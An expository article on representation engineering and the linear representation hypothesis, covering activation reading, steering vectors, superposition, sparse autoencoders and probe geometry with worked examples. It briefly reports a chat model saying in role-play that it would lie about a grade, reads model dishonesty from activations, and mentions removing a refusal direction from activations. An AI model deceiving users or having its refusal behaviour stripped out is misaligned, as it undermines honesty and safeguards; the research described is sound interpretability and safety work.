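# Representation engineering: reading and editing the dispositions of language models, and the evidence for linear structure

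## What does it mean to read or edit a disposition inside a language model?

Representation engineering is a family of methods for finding patterns in a neural network's internal activity that go with a concept or a way of behaving, and for changing those patterns to change what the network does. Researchers apply it mainly to large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the field and set out its aims, which are to make AI systems more transparent and to detect and adjust traits that matter for safety, such as honesty or a tendency to seek power. The methods require access to the numbers inside the model, so its developer can use them, as can anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights, but ordinary chatbot users cannot.

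### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table and retrieves a vector, that is, a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a stack of layers then works on these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the process in a way that suits the present subject. The layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something about the noun to which "it" refers. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. (Researchers usually count each pair as one layer. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 of them.)

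Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an output from the vector and adds that output back in. If e is the embedding at one position and o₁, o₂, … are the outputs of successive layers at that position, then after k layers the vector is

x = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₖ

This running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a channel through which layers communicate. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model converts the scores to probabilities, samples a token from them, and repeats the process with that token added to the text.

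An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A prompt of 1,000 tokens passing through 96 layers therefore produces 96,000 activations in the residual stream, and in the largest models each has tens of thousands of coordinates. There is little reason to expect each coordinate to stand for something. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, correspondingly rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically. A direction at any angle to the coordinate axes is therefore just as good a candidate for carrying meaning as a single coordinate.

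### Scoring an activation along a direction

Such a line is a direction, and a vector v pointing along it specifies it. The dot product of an activation a with v, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, measures how far a lies along v.

a · v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The dot product of an activation a and a direction v equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of fixed length, it is largest when they point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. For example, let v be the two-dimensional vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The activation (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and the activation (−1, 0.5) scores −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. If higher scores corresponded to favourable reviews, the first activation would count as favourable and the second as roughly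 neutral.

Editing uses the same vector. Adding three times v to the first activation gives (3.8, 3.4), which scores 5.0. When v has length 1, adding α times v raises the score by α. A higher score does not guarantee a change in behaviour, because the effect on the text depends on what the remaining layers compute from the altered activation.

We have reason to hope that later layers will respond to an edit. Every layer begins by taking dot products between the residual stream (after rescaling it) and its own weights, so a later layer can detect a property laid out along a direction in a single step. The linear representation hypothesis makes the stronger claim that models do encode concepts this way, and most of the methods depend on some version of it.

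### Concepts and dispositions

A concept is a property of a text or a situation, such as a statement being true, a review being favourable or a request being dangerous. A disposition is a tendency of the model to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as flattering the user or refusing dangerous requests. The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) applies "concept" to any feature that humans can understand, including personality traits. Zou and colleagues distinguish concepts from "functions", which are processes such as lying. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between static and dynamic properties of a model.

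We can define a model's disposition toward a behaviour B, such as lying to the user, as the pattern of probabilities P(B | s) that it does B across a range of situations s. An edit changes the disposition only if it shifts these probabilities across that range, including in situations not used to design the edit.

A single answer reveals little about a model's disposition, as an example from Zou and colleagues shows. They asked a chat model to play a student who had earned a D-minus and had then thrown out the teacher's gradebook before the grade reached the system. Asked what the student would tell the teacher, the model answered that it would report the D-minus because honesty was important. When the prompt also said that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model answered that it would claim a B-plus, and remarked that this was a lie. Each answer is one sample from a tendency that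 varies with the pressure in the scene, so studying one answer would not reveal the other or establish whether the model is honest.

A concept such as sentiment is easier to study than a disposition, because a person can label sentences as favourable or unfavourable and compare their activations directly. To study a disposition, the researcher first has to get the model to produce the behaviour. Zou and colleagues therefore gathered their data in two ways. For a concept, they showed the model a passage, asked how much of the concept it contained, and by default kept the activation at the last token of the question. For a function, they ran the model on a pair of prompts, one calling for the behaviour and one not, and kept the activations from every token of the response, because they reasoned that the model is engaged in the behaviour throughout. One difficulty with the second method is that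 a model told to lie by a prompt may be in quite a different internal state from one that lies to escape a bad grade.

Checking the result is also harder. A reader can see whether a verb is in the right form, but behavioural traits, as Wehner and colleagues observe, are abstract, often depend on context, and are hard to specify. Honesty is particularly hard to check. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest one asserts what it takes to be true, even if it is mistaken. Researchers can grade truthfulness against the facts, but to grade honesty they also need an independent measure of what the model takes to be true, which is itself something they hope to read from activations.

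A model's disposition to behave in a certain way is in its weights, which determine how it responds to every text. A single activation comes from one moment in one text, and can at most show that the behaviour is under way or likely to follow. Reading a disposition therefore means finding a direction whose scores correlate with the behaviour across many situations, and editing one means intervening to make the behaviour more or less frequent across them.

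### Reading and control

Zou and colleagues divided their programme into representation reading and representation control. In reading, researchers look for a direction, called a reading vector, that predicts a concept or function from activations. In control, they change the activations, or the weights that produce them, and observe the effect on the output. Reading alone yields only a correlation, but if a direction also works for control, there is some causal evidence for it. Zou and colleagues warned, however, that what is effective for reading may not be effective for control.

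One of their early results used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard way to score its multiple-choice form is to take the answer the model rates as the most probable text. Scored this way, the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat, a 2023 Meta model, got 29.9% right. When the researchers instead picked the answer whose activation scored highest along a truthfulness direction, accuracy rose to between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. They concluded that the model often "knowingly" gave answers at odds with its internal concept of truth, and was to that extent dishonest.

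The figures better support a more modest conclusion, that much of the gap seems to come from how the model was questioned. Asking the same model to rate the truthfulness of each answer in words brought accuracy to 59.2%, with no access to activations. Ranking texts by probability is a poor substitute for an assertion. Still, the information was present in the activations, and the standard test did not detect it.

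### Top-down and bottom-up

In their 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues also took a position in a debate about how to understand neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability, the better-established approach, tries to reverse engineer a network from its parts: neurons (single units within a layer), attention heads (the components of an attention layer) and circuits (small groups of such components that together carry out a task). Elhage and colleagues compared this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Zou and colleagues called mechanistic interpretability bottom-up and their own approach top-down, because theirs starts with a high-level property such as honesty and looks for the pattern of activity that goes with it.

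The contrast comes from cognitive neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named for Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, explains cognition by particular neurons and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named for John Hopfield, explains it by representational spaces, which are made up of patterns of activity across populations of neurons, and by how activity moves through those spaces. For example, a monkey might watch a cloud of dots and report which way most of them are drifting. A researcher taking the Sherringtonian view would trace the signal from cells that respond to motion to cells that add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. One taking the Hopfieldian view would plot the joint activity of many cells as a point in a space, with one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the choice, and trace how that point moves during the trial.

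Part of the case for working from the top down applies to complex systems in general. It is seldom useful to study psychology through neurotransmitters, or a program through its assembly code, even if the higher level may be derivable from the lower in principle. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Laura Hiscott restated this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They pointed out that meteorologists do not track molecules, and argued that an account of a model whose weights fill terabytes cannot be both complete and short enough for a person to grasp. They added that a decade of mechanistic work had produced little of lasting use.

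Both publications also rely on the finding that networks often keep working after researchers delete entire layers, which Zou and colleagues considered incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. This argument is weaker than it appears, because deleting a layer in a residual stream removes one term from a long sum and leaves the others in place. We should therefore expect some robustness even under the circuit researchers' own description.

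### Why circuit researchers were doubtful

The main objection is that finding where a concept shows up does not explain how the model computed it or what the model does with it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, which starts from the network's components to find the role each one plays, from concept-based work, which starts from a role and looks for components that fill it. Concept-based work risks imposing a human concept on a network that may represent the world in different categories, and a classifier trained on the network's activations can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the concept.

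*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, gives simple cases in which this would happen. In one, a model takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair (x, y) in the data falls on a complicated curve. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve and may well think it important, although no computation in the model uses it. In another, a layer of ten neurons is trained to produce x², and the next step uses only one direction in that ten-dimensional space. The other nine are by-products, and it is impossible to tell from the activations alone which direction is used. In the post's terms, methods that study only activations tend to find features of the activations when the aim is to find features of the model.

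The post is mainly about methods that break activations down into many components without human labels, but it argues that the problem affects nearly any method that studies one activation space in isolation. Defenders of representation engineering can reply that if pushing activations along a direction changes the model's behaviour, later layers must be sensitive to that direction. Participants in *What's the theory of impact for activation vectors*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had already disagreed about how much this kind of control proves. One considered it "probably only weak validation" of a reading, and expected better evidence from testing the reading directly in varied conditions. Another saw little need for the vectors to explain anything. This participant viewed alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as intended, as quantitative engineering, in which a vector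 that reduces flattery or false statements is one more useful tool.

These two participants were judging the method by different standards, and the neuroscience analogy does not show that it meets the more ambitious one. A Hopfieldian explanation covers both the representational spaces and the transformations that carry activity from one space to the next. A reading vector marks one line in the space of one layer, so it is only the beginning of an explanation, even by the standard that Zou and colleagues chose.

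### Growth of the field

Several groups had been adding vectors to activations before or alongside the 2023 paper, under names such as activation steering and activation engineering. Wehner and colleagues reviewed more than 130 papers in 2025 and noted that over 100 had appeared within a year. Behavioural traits such as harmfulness and honesty were the most popular targets, with 56 papers reporting success in steering them and 8 reporting failure. For truthfulness alone, 17 experiments were reported as successful and 1 as unsuccessful. Wehner and colleagues advise caution about these totals because researchers are less likely to publish failed attempts. *REVEAL* (2026), a paper on the internal states of AI agents, still divides the field into reading and control.

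The emphasis of representation engineering has shifted from transparency toward control. Zou and colleagues introduced it as an approach to transparency, with control as one of its two branches. Wehner and colleagues define it as a class of techniques that manipulate a model's representations "in order to control its behavior", and list better understanding among the advantages.

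## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

Most of these methods depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which has no single agreed statement. In a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch of the University of Chicago called it "widely believed folk wisdom" and recalled that he soon stopped trying to decide whether it was true and tried instead to work out what it meant. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The phrase refers to several different claims in these papers, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

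### Analogies between word vectors

The idea goes back to word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the differences between such vectors can be regular. If emb(w) is the vector for the word w, then

emb("king") − emb("queen") ≈ emb("man") − emb("woman")

When this holds, the same vector v leads from the masculine word to the feminine one in both pairs, so emb("queen") ≈ emb("king") + v. Gender then corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, and adding a vector along that direction to a word's embedding can change the word's gender.

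Researchers test for such regularities with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" They compute emb(b) − emb(a) + emb(c) and choose the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on one such test. It scored below 30% on a larger test that Anna Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether one finds linear structure depends on the vectors, the relation and the test questions. For example, a set of vectors may have a regular offset for gender but not for parts and wholes.

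### Features as directions, and superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis the form that most later work has used. They wrote of "features", meaning the properties of an input that a network represents, where representation engineers usually write of concepts. In a linear representation, each feature i has its own direction wᵢ, and an activation in which the features are present to the degrees x₁, x₂, … is the sum

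a = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

The activation for an angry letter in French would contain an anger vector, a letter vector and a French vector, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that can write about almost anything would seem to need many more features than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network uses more directions than it has dimensions and lets them be slightly off perpendicular. This causes interference, because a reading taken along one direction picks up a little of the others. The network can tolerate the interference if its features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at any one time.

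Roe and Goldstein, in *alternative models of superposition*, recall the smallest example from the 2022 paper, a toy network that represents five features in two dimensions. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with value 1, the activation scores 1 along that feature's direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. A later step that discards every score below 0.5 recovers the active feature. If two non-neighbouring features are both active with value 1, each scores only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them scores 0.62, so the same step discards both active features and keeps the inactive one.

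Because of superposition, researchers cannot find features by looking at one coordinate at a time. Many use a sparse autoencoder instead, a small network that they train on a large store of activations. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies an activation by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets negative results to zero, which leaves a long list of coefficients z₁, …, zₘ, usually many more than the activation has coordinates. Its second half, the decoder, uses the coefficients to rebuild the activation from learned directions d₁, …, dₘ:

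â = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training minimises a quantity such as

|a − â|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many coefficients at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts on which a coefficient is large and name the feature if those texts have something in common. This kind of autoencoder expresses any activations as a sum of directions, even if the network built them in some other way. Interpretable results therefore lend the hypothesis some support, but the method cannot test whether activations are sums of directions, because it assumes they are.

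### All features, or only some?

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) of Google DeepMind's interpretability team distinguished two versions of the claim that "features are directions". The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong version is that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because successful examples, however many, don't show how much of the network works differently.

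The difference matters for safety. If the strong version is true and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand, a long enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely, and a safety team could search it for dangerous ones. Smith calls the second condition monosemanticity and treats it as a separate assumption. If only the weak version is true, the catalogue may not contain what the team is looking for.

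Some estimates of how many features remain to be found also assume the strong version. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah described a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features, including ones for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Claude had also learned about small coffee shops in the city, and Olah inferred that there were at least a hundred times as many features still to find. This follows only if a model needs a separate direction for each thing it has learned. Smith doubted that it does, and drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of tacit representation. A chess program might store the rule for how knights move and look it up, or it might equally have heuristics that together produce legal knight moves, with no part that encodes the rule.

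Smith also expected monosemanticity, the idea that each feature has one clear meaning, to fail in some cases. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter that doesn't correspond to anything in its input or output. An autoencoder with a very large dictionary can also mislead. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs only six directions, but the autoencoder may learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that the title should have said the strong hypothesis is wrong, and that the view had become much less common.

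The strong version is falsifiable, and there are counterexamples, such as the circle in which some models represent the days of the week. Lee and colleagues observe that nobody can refute the weak version, because it covers only "some" features, and its defender can always reply that a feature found not to be linear was not one of them.

### Does a linear feature have to be one-dimensional?

Olah responded to the weekday circles by separating two ideas that the 2022 definition had combined. One is that features are one-dimensional, so each lies along a single line. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and Olah reserved the word "linear" for this. When several features are present, their vectors add up (composition as addition), and when a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer and keeps its direction (intensity as scaling).

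A circle of weekdays can be linear by this definition. The direction within the circle's plane represents the day, and the distance from zero represents how strongly that day is present. Tuesday has its own ray, so a probe or a steering vector for Tuesday makes sense. A network in which doubling the vector for Tuesday turned it into Wednesday would not be linear.

Olah thought that addition and scaling mattered far more than one-dimensionality. Most existing methods would need little change to handle multidimensional features, but if vectors did not add and scale, researchers would have to rethink even how to interpret a model's weights. Allowing multidimensional features makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A researcher who finds no single direction for a concept can look for a plane or a larger subspace. The scaling rule restricts what counts, but more patterns will fit as the number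 of dimensions grows.

### Subspace, measurement and intervention

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three versions of the hypothesis in the literature, based on how researchers use a direction. In the subspace version, all pairs of words that differ only in one concept, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender, have representations whose differences lie along the same line. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept's value. In the intervention version, adding a suitable steering vector changes the concept's value without affecting other concepts.

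They showed how the three are related at a model's last layer. Let x be the final activation, and let u_y be the row of the final matrix that belongs to the token y. The score of y is x · u_y, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(x · u_y) / (sum of exp(x · u_z) over all tokens z)

When we compare two tokens, the denominators cancel:

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = x · (u_queen − u_king)

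The vector u_queen − u_king is therefore a linear probe, requiring no training, for whether the model will produce "queen" rather than "king". If the subspace version holds, the difference vectors for "woman" and "man" and for other such pairs point in the same direction, so one vector p is a gender probe for all of them.

A steering vector has to meet a different condition. Adding s to x changes the score along p by s · p. If s is to change gender and leave the language of the text alone, then

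s · p_gender > 0 and s · p_language = 0

The second condition also applies to every other concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The right steering vector for gender therefore depends on the probes for other concepts, and steering with p_gender itself will generally have side effects.

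### Why angles depend on a choice

There would be no side effects if the probes for separable concepts were at right angles to each other, but training does not guarantee this. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every final activation x with Ax, and replace every output vector u with A⁻ᵀu + c, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A and c is any fixed vector. The new score of a token is

(Ax) · (A⁻ᵀu + c) = x · u + (Ax) · c

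The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions, even though the angles differ.

For example, suppose activations are two-dimensional. At first, the probe for "female" is (1, 0), the probe for "French" is (0, 1), and each probe also works as the steering vector for its concept. Let A be the matrix that adds an activation's second coordinate to its first.

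| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Probe for "female" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe for "French" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Steering vector for "female" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Steering vector for "French" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Scores for "female" and "French" | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Angle between the two probes | 90° | 135° |
| Angle between the two steering vectors | 90° | 45° |

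After the change, adding the steering vector for "female" raises the female score from 2 to 3 and leaves the French score at 1. Adding the probe for "female" instead raises the female score to 4 and lowers the French score to 0.

The dot product is an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors and so defines lengths and angles. Other inner products have the form pᵀMq, where M is a suitable symmetric matrix. Park and colleagues looked for an M that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, so that pᵀMq = 0 whenever p and q are probes for two such concepts. They call this a causal inner product, and it also turns probes into steering vectors. If s = Mp, then s · q = pᵀMq = 0 for the probe q of every separable concept, and s · p = pᵀMp is positive, so s meets both conditions for a steering vector. In the example above, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) is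 such an M, and it converts the probe (1, −1) into the steering vector (1, 0).

To find M for a real model, they assumed that a randomly chosen word's value on one concept is nearly independent of its value on a separable one. Several matrices meet this condition. They chose the inverse of the output vectors' covariance matrix, but acknowledged that they had no principle for preferring it. The covariance matrix records how the vectors' coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, 26 of the 27 concepts they tried had a consistent direction. Adding the computed male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. Later theoretical work such as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the shared space that the inner product defined by M creates.

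### Near-orthogonality by chance

Park and colleagues also reported that most pairs among their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, and took this as a sign that the inner product reflects meaning. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that vectors are nearly perpendicular practically everywhere, even where they should not be. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is about 1/√n in size. This LLaMA-2 model has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine is about 0.016, and the vectors are roughly one degree from perpendicular. Rescaling by the covariance matrix can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

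A follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being about an animal. One prediction was that v_mammal − v_animal should be perpendicular to v_animal. It nearly was, and the relation failed when a random vector r replaced v_animal. Lee and colleagues point out a related difficulty with this comparison. The test with r was bound to fail whatever the model had learned, because v_mammal · r is close to zero, so (v_mammal − r) · r is close to −|r|², which is far from zero.

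These objections remove most of the support that orthogonality seemed to give. They do not affect the derivation of s = Mp or the steering results, which could have turned out differently. In the 2023 data, related concepts such as different verb endings also had inner products clearly above zero, which chance would not produce. But some of that overlap may arise only because many of the verb pairs start from the same base form.

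### Tying each claim to a model, a place and a dataset

The theorems of 2023 apply only to the last layer. Experiments on reading and steering tend to work best in the middle of a model, and one study of traits such as refusal and flattery found layer 15 of 28 to be the most effective. Why linear structure should be clearest there is an open problem, according to Lee and colleagues. They object to the habit of citing "the" hypothesis to justify a method when the supporting results concern another layer or another concept. In September 2026 they proposed that every claim should name a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

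average over the dataset of loss(W·a(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here a(x) is the activation for the input x, f(x) is the correct value of the feature, and ε is the error the researcher will tolerate. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula requires a linear probe that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

Meeting this condition establishes decodability but not causal use. Lee and colleagues define a representation as causally used if a specified intervention on it changes the model's output in the way that a real change in the feature would.

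An experiment with the board game Othello shows why a feature needs an exact definition. Neel Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to read the board from the activations of a model trained on game records. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy. A researcher could therefore have concluded that the model does or does not represent the board linearly, depending on which labels they used.

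A claim can be shown to be false if all four items are fixed and ε is chosen in advance. But such a claim is less general, since success with one model gives no grounds for expecting success with the next. Lee and colleagues concede that nobody can yet explain why some combinations of model, location, feature and dataset give linear representations and others do not. Anyone who wants to steer a disposition that nobody has tried before needs that explanation.

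### Probes and steering vectors as different objects

Another September 2026 paper, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026), starts from the kind of mismatch seen in the two-dimensional example. A steering vector obtained by subtracting one average activation from another is a displacement in activation space. If an invertible matrix A transforms the activations, the displacement v becomes Av. A linear probe is a function that takes an activation and returns a number, and its weights w must become A⁻ᵀw to keep returning the same number. Software stores both as lists of n numbers, so researchers often compare them by cosine, or add a probe's weights to activations as if they were a steering vector. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into displacements consistently under every invertible A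 is the useless one that sends every probe to zero. A useful conversion needs an inner product, which is a further assumption about the model.

They conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that anyone who makes one should state which transformations only redescribe the same representation. Mathematicians call such a collection of transformations a group and the way it changes the vectors a group action, which explains the title. A claim is stronger if it remains true under more transformations.

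| Transformations that count as redescription | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, with a shift | Which points lie on a common line; the dimension of a subspace |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, with a shift | The above, and angles between directions |
| Rotations and reflections, with a shift | The above, and lengths, including the size of a steering vector |

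Yao and colleagues find that researchers in well-known studies switch between these rows without saying so. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for refusal. They added it to activations at full length, an edit that depends on the vector's size, and they also removed each activation's component along it, an edit that depends only on the line the vector lies on. Both edits worked, and the researchers presented both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Under the stricter accounting, each edit supports a different claim, and the combined conclusion is stronger than either claim.

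One can object that the angles and lengths in a particular model's weights are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that a finding based on such facts is about that set of weights, and that anyone who wants to generalise from it should first show that the same geometry reappears in other training runs. This requirement matters little to an engineer who wants to make one model less prone to flattery, but it matters more to a researcher who claims to have found how language models represent honesty.

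### How many features can a layer hold?

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put the difference between the two kinds of vector to mathematical use. Following the 2022 formulation, they take an activation to be a sum z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. They call this linear representation. Linear accessibility is the further property that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation recovers zᵢ to within an error ε. The probe for feature i returns

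z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(bᵢ · a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ · aₘ)

For the result to be close to zᵢ, bᵢ · aᵢ should be about 1, and the probe should be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features. The representation vectors need not be perpendicular to one another.

Garg and colleagues then asked how many dimensions a layer needs to hold m features when at most k are active at once. If later computation can decode the features by any method, older results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from a few measurements, show that the layer needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. For linear probes, which require more dimensions, they proved that on the order of k² log m are enough and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Giving the probes a constant term and a nonlinear activation function does not reduce this requirement much.

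The proof that k² log m is enough gives each feature a random vector whose coordinates are all 1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. When d is large enough, every pair of vectors has a dot product smaller than ε/k, so k active features together disturb a reading by less than ε. The chance that a given pair breaks this limit falls exponentially as d grows, so d only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of features. For feature values between −1 and 1, 10 active features and an error below 0.5, the formula gives about 23,000 dimensions for a million features and 34,000 for a billion. With 20 active features, it gives about 91,000 for a million. The number of dimensions therefore depends much more on how many features are active together than on how many the layer stores. These figures guarantee the error for every possible combination of active features, and fewer dimensions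 could be enough if occasional mistakes were acceptable.

The theorem shows that superposition on a vast scale is possible with linear reading, but it doesn't show that training produces it. Under the theorem, probes can work even when all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction and each feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its own representation vector. Garg and colleagues found that limiting the lengths of the vectors excludes such cases. If no vector is much longer than 1 and the errors are small, each feature's probe and representation vector nearly coincide, and the vectors of different features are nearly perpendicular. One direction per feature is then enough for both reading and steering.

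## How is a concept read from a model's activations?

Researchers must find a concept's direction before they can read or steer along it. They usually start with a word for the concept, such as "truthfulness", and estimate the direction from a model's activations on a collection of example texts. Zou and colleagues named their procedure linear artificial tomography (LAT), after brain scans that record a volunteer's neural activity during a task. They give the model a task that should engage the concept, record its activations, and fit a direction to them.

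### Choosing the prompt and the token

To read truthfulness, Zou and colleagues asked the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer, gave it a question and an answer, and ended the prompt with the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The next word should be a judgement, so whatever the model has computed about the answer's truthfulness should be available in the activations at the last token. The template greatly affects accuracy, and readings became much less accurate when the researchers gave a model descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant events without asking about happiness.

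The main alternative to reading at the last token is reading at the token that names the concept, which can be less affected by hints in the prompt. In one test, the user suggested a random answer before asking for the model's view. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat, the hint reduced the accuracy of happiness readings from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the word "happiness". On science questions, however, the 70-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy at the end of the concept word than at the last token.

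For a function such as honesty, the researchers used the template to prompt the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. They put the same statement after both prompts as the model's response and recorded the activation at each token of the statement. They used only true statements to compute the honesty vector. The two halves of a pair differ in the role the prompt assigns and in how the model is prepared to continue.

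### From activations to a reading vector

Subtracting one activation from another removes what they have in common, such as the effect of the template's wording. For a concept, Zou and colleagues randomly paired unlabelled passages, usually 5 to 128 pairs, subtracted one activation in each pair from the other, and scaled the differences to the same length. For a function, they subtracted the activation under the dishonest prompt from the matching activation under the honest prompt.

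They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If the differences are d₁, …, dₙ and their mean is m, the first principal component is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

((d₁ − m) · v)² + ((d₂ − m) · v)² + … + ((dₙ − m) · v)²

This v is the reading vector.

For honesty, every difference runs from dishonest to honest, so their mean m includes the honesty direction, and PCA would subtract it along with everything else the differences share. Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every second difference, which brings the mean close to zero and makes honesty an axis along which the differences vary a great deal. Random pairs of passages don't need this correction, because the passage with more of the concept comes first about half the time.

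Zou and colleagues describe LAT as unsupervised because PCA uses no labels, but a few labels are still needed afterwards. The sum above is the same for v and −v, so PCA finds a line but does not determine which end is "true", and someone has to check a few examples with known answers. PCA also produces a vector at every layer, and the researchers used labelled examples to choose among them. For one of their truthfulness vectors, they used 25 labelled science questions to choose both the sign and the layer.

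The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. With one set of examples, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat scored 54.2% on TruthfulQA at the layer chosen this way and 64.2% at the layer that scored best on the test. PCA can also find the wrong feature when a random sample of passages happens to vary most in some superficial respect. Zou and colleagues reported that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average for this reason.

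### A worked example

Suppose activations have three coordinates. Under the honest prompt a model produces (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), and for the same two statements under the dishonest prompt it produces (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The simplest way to get a direction is the difference in means:

(3.5, 1.5, 0.5) − (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) = (2, 1, 0)

The honest mean scores 2 × 3.5 + 1.5 = 8.5 along this vector and the dishonest mean scores 3.5, so the midpoint is 6. A new activation (1, 3, 2) scores 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, which is on the dishonest side.

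PCA finds the same line here if the differences alternate in sign. Both pairs differ by exactly (2, 1, 0), so reversing the sign of one gives (2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0), and the first principal component is (0.89, 0.45, 0) or its negative. If neither is reversed, the mean is also (2, 1, 0), and nothing is left after PCA subtracts it.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, gives a different answer. It computes a probability p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and adjusts w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. With a small penalty on large weights, w points almost exactly along (5, 4, 1). Along that direction, both honest activations score 24, both dishonest ones score 10, and the midpoint is 17. The new activation scores 19, so the probe classifies it as honest.

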